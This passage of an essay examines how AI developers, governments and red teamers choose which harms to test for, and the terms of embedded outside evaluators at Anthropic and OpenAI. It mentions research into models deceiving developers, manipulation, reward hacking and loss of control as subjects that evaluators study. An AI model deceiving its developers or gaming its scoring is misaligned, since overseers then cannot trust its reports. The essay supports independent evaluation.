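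A developer may still test for a risk that its framework omits. Developers often publish bias scores with a new model, and in October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests. Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses the biological threshold, but a poor bias score triggers no such requirement.

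### Why the lists concentrate on catastrophes

The usual reason for focusing on extinction risks is their severity. In a 2023 interview quoted by Silva, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was asked about present-day dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction is irreversible, whereas a company can correct a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected.

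This is a strong argument for putting extinction first, but the frameworks also cover smaller harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths. Ordinary failures can add up to that many, and some of the 272 experts made a similar point about fraud losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills a million people, which is 1,000 deaths a year on average. A second model answers 500 million health questions a year and misunderstands speakers of one dialect so badly that one answer in 250,000 leads to a death, which is 2,000 deaths a year. The first model would trigger most frameworks, but the second probably would not, because none of its capabilities crosses a threshold.

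There are still good reasons to worry more about the first model. A million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and governments, an effect that an average doesn't capture, and a developer could fix the second model after the first few dozen deaths. But that would require somebody to be counting deaths by dialect, the kind of test the frameworks leave optional.

Developers also employ biologists and security experts and can test a model before anyone else has seen it, whereas a housing charity could not tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. These advantages explain why developers should run the biological tests, but not why they should leave out discrimination, which they are also well equipped to measure. Developers can argue, as the drafters of the EU code did, that other laws deal with discrimination, but the companies those laws cover often can't detect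 a small bias in a model they did not build.

Silva also objects that developers wrote the frameworks internally, without democratic debate or consultation with communities. NVIDIA and Cohere wrote theirs the same way but still listed discrimination as a risk, so internal drafting doesn't always produce the same list. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which may give it a reason to take ordinary failures seriously. But neither company makes models as capable as those of the other three developers, and neither has had much visible influence on those three.

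### Governments narrow their institutes' work

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to a complete loss of control over AI. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would prioritise risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

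Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". That is believable, since most of its published tests had concerned weapons, hacking and the strength of models' safeguards. The institute also looks beyond security, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

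The American institute's remit changed more. In 2023 the Commerce Department planned to include harmful algorithmic discrimination in its guidance. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign AI systems and help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. That last job can conflict with testing, because a foreign regulator could use an unflattering result as a reason to regulate.

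In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI's parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. CAISI does test for this one kind of bias, which its government cares about. That autumn it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as American models did.

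Neither government offered evidence that discrimination by AI had become a smaller problem. They could reasonably have argued that a small institute must specialise and that other agencies enforce equality law, though those agencies don't normally get to test a frontier model before its release. "Demonstrable" is also an odd reason for leaving out discrimination, because HireVue and Amsterdam could both measure differences between groups, while no experiment can show how likely a biological attack is.

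By October 2026, AI companies had also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such an accord adds outside scrutiny, but if the companies pick the evaluators, they regain some control over what is tested.

### Does safety research leave out race?

Developers and governments take many of their tests from published research. Silva examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to sort them into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. In a second pass over the likely safety and ethics papers, the model kept 6,408 and recorded their methods, the harms they mentioned and whether they discussed race.

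The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213). Of the 2,182 safety papers from those six years, eight mentioned race, six of them only in passing. None named Black or African-diaspora communities.

These last figures result partly from the study's definitions. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper on social bias in a language model counted as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Most research on race therefore counted as ethics, regardless of how the researchers would have classified it.

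A different classification rule could change the result greatly. Race was a main topic of 254 papers, nearly all of them classified as ethics. If a broader definition of safety had moved 100 of these (a hypothetical number) into the safety category, 108 of 2,282 safety papers would have mentioned race, or 4.7% instead of 0.4%. A broader definition has precedent, since Stanford's *HELM Safety* includes discrimination among its categories.

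Another of the paper's main findings is that 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people. This finding has the same problem, because the definition of ethics included harm to people.

Silva says the narrow definition was deliberate, because it matches the one in developers' frameworks. The paper offers three checks that are meant to be independent of that definition. One measures how often safety papers mention race, but it is not independent, because the definitions had already removed most papers on race from that group.

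In another check, based on vocabulary, only three of the 254 papers describe racial harm in safety terms, alone or alongside ethics terms. This count doesn't depend on how the papers were classified, but "bias" and "fairness" counted as ethics terms, and it is hard to write about racial discrimination without such words. The result shows that researchers rarely use safety terms for racial harm, not that they consider it unimportant to safety.

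Three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers on race, though they accepted only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. The paper's figures imply that among safety and ethics papers combined, race was a main topic in about 9% at the ethics conferences, 5% at the language-processing conferences and 1% at the general machine-learning conferences. Safety research appears almost entirely at the last two kinds of conference, so safety researchers are less likely to come across work on race. The 5% figure suggests, however, that safety research and work on race are less separate at language-processing conferences than the overall figures indicate.

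Two other findings also hold up fairly well against the objection about definitions. First, race was not a main topic in any of the 91 safety papers grouped under tests for harmful or untrustworthy output, even though the group's definition included biased output. The model was given only abstracts, however, so it would have missed a benchmark that includes racial abuse as one category but doesn't mention it in the abstract. Second, several ethics papers found that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that blocks harmless sentences in one dialect is a faulty safety measure, and its developers may never see the research if it appears at a conference they don't attend.

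A second model's labels agreed almost perfectly with the first model's on which abstracts named Black communities, but only moderately on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper to keep it in the study.

Silva draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were all of humanity, and concludes that a harm is called a "catastrophe" or "bias" depending on who suffers it. The counts can't establish this, because they are also consistent with most safety researchers studying models and hardly mentioning victims of any kind. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red teaming and alignment training made up 72% of safety papers, and 37% of safety papers didn't frame their work in terms of any harm. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk,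 so research on catastrophes can hardly have displaced research on race.

About 1% of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Researchers who seldom study people have few chances to learn from them about harms the research has overlooked.

### Where red teamers get their harms

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create, reuse or evaluate collections of prompts for red-teaming language models. The interviewees' choice of harms to test for depended partly on their professional backgrounds, which affected whether they approached the work as open exploration or as a classification task. Some did the work to record the tricks people were already using on chatbots, while others did it to fill a technical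 gap or meet a regulation.

Practitioners wrote new prompts, adapted older collections or took prompts from people's conversations with models. Adapting an older collection saves time but carries over its definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used collections, each with its own definition. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, harm is what human raters judged harmful. HarmBench takes its categories from earlier lists. AdvBench defines harm as breaking a model's safety constraints, so the developer's own rules determine what the test covers. If those rules don't mention bad housing advice, a tester using that definition has no reason to look for it.

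The interviews also suggest that practitioners tend to overlook the context of a conversation, the kind of interaction and the particular user. An answer about painkiller doses may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to a suicidal teenager, but a set of single prompts doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Practitioners found that risks also arise over several turns and between languages and cultures.

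Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace part of the problem to red teaming's military origins. Red teams originally played the enemy, and many testers still picture danger as a hostile person trying to break the system. They therefore look for misuse by criminals and spies more than for harm to ordinary users asking ordinary questions. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute suggests a similar focus.

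Interviews with 22 people can show how such choices happen, but not how common each one is. They also help explain why race is so rare in safety benchmarks. If each team starts from the previous team's list, race can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly saw what a developer chose to send them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Both companies then arranged for "embedded" evaluators to work in their offices.

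Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

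| Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and safety practices | Anthropic can't block a report but can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
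| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

#### Who sets the scope

In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI also chose the assessors, and its first agreements all concern alignment and safeguards.

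Some evaluators have more freedom within those limits than others. According to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI selected the training run that METR would examine, but METR may set its own priorities within it. HireVue likewise chose the product that ORCAA would audit. METR's arrangement is better in one respect, because it covers the largest run, which is an obvious place to look for serious problems and not an easy target.

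Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of selected tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each member of the team.

Transluce also works on child safety outside this pilot, but its agreement with OpenAI doesn't cover it. One argument for this division is that researchers can test a public chatbot's behaviour towards children from outside, while reading an unreleased model's unedited reasoning requires inside access. But outsiders can't see OpenAI's internal records of harm to children, which an embedded evaluator might have been able to see.

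Critics complained about access more than subject matter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

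Conversations are especially important for deciding what a test should cover. In the HireVue audit, auditors learned about the problem of very short answers through interviews. An evaluator who can read only the documents on an agreed list will have trouble discovering that the list is missing something.

#### Who pays

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, as reported in Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

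An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, and a harsh report in January could make those negotiations harder. However, METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, and OpenAI still reached a preliminary agreement with it for another monitoring assessment.

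Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like ordinary contracting for OpenAI, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main job is not to report publicly on OpenAI's conduct.

#### Who may redact

The terms have improved quickly. Before the October announcement, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic used neither power and that METR changed only minor points in response to Anthropic's comments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic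 has given up the veto under its new arrangement with METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

The remaining power to redact is hard to remove completely, because some findings could help an attacker and others could reveal a trade secret to a competitor. A person who knew about earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that information about a model's risk is sometimes also valuable intellectual property. If a secret training method makes a model deceptive, an evaluator can't explain the finding without describing the method.

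Apollo Research negotiated terms with OpenAI that let it tell readers something about what its reports leave out. OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and how far readers can judge it. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz. Readers of Meta's four-page summary on India had no comparable way to learn what was missing.

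Transluce has a similar right to report which requests OpenAI declined. Its unredacted findings also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over OpenAI and can hear disputes, but nobody outside the company will be able to check what it does with the findings.

#### Who is missing

None of the published terms lets affected communities help choose what the evaluators examine. This is understandable for some questions, such as whether AI systems could escape their developers' control, because almost everyone would be affected and no neighbourhood council or patients' group could claim to represent them all. Elected governments have the best claim to do so, but they have no role in these agreements.

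It is easier to name people who should be involved in testing for manipulation. Parents, teachers and people who have become dependent on a chatbot could describe what manipulation looks like over weeks of use. An evaluator could interview them without showing them anything confidential, as ORCAA interviewed organisations representing job candidates. These interviews would take little effort compared with six weeks of work inside OpenAI.

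### Declaring what a test leaves out

A modest remedy would be for every benchmark and evaluation to state what it does not cover. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed do not. The new embedded evaluators have gone further than most benchmark designers. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential, and its reports will list questions it could not assess. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

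Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. That sentence is far more informative than a general promise of independence.

Declarations would be most valuable when read together. It is reasonable for one biological test to leave out discrimination. But if a regulator collected the declarations for every test of a model and all of them listed discrimination as excluded, it would have found a gap that no single evaluator was responsible for. At present, finding that gap would require reading hundreds of papers, most of which would not list what their tests excluded.

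The main weakness is that people can declare only the omissions they know about. Amsterdam's data scientists apparently never thought of testing for bias against parents, so they would not have listed it as an omission. A declaration would have helped only if they had published it early enough for someone on welfare to read it and notice what was missing. A list of exclusions published with the results still informs the buyer, but it comes too late for outsiders to object before testing starts.

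Companies could also turn the declaration into a formality by copying the same lawyer-written page, which disclaims a wide range of risks. Buyers are unlikely to read a long list such as AILuminate's, so the most important exclusions should appear next to the score.

A good declaration would give a reason for each important exclusion and name whoever is supposed to test for that harm instead. For example, a developer could write that it has left discrimination to the companies that build hiring tools on its model, and that nobody has checked whether they test for it. This would be much more useful than "This evaluation does not cover discrimination," because an employer about to buy one of those tools would know what to ask the seller.
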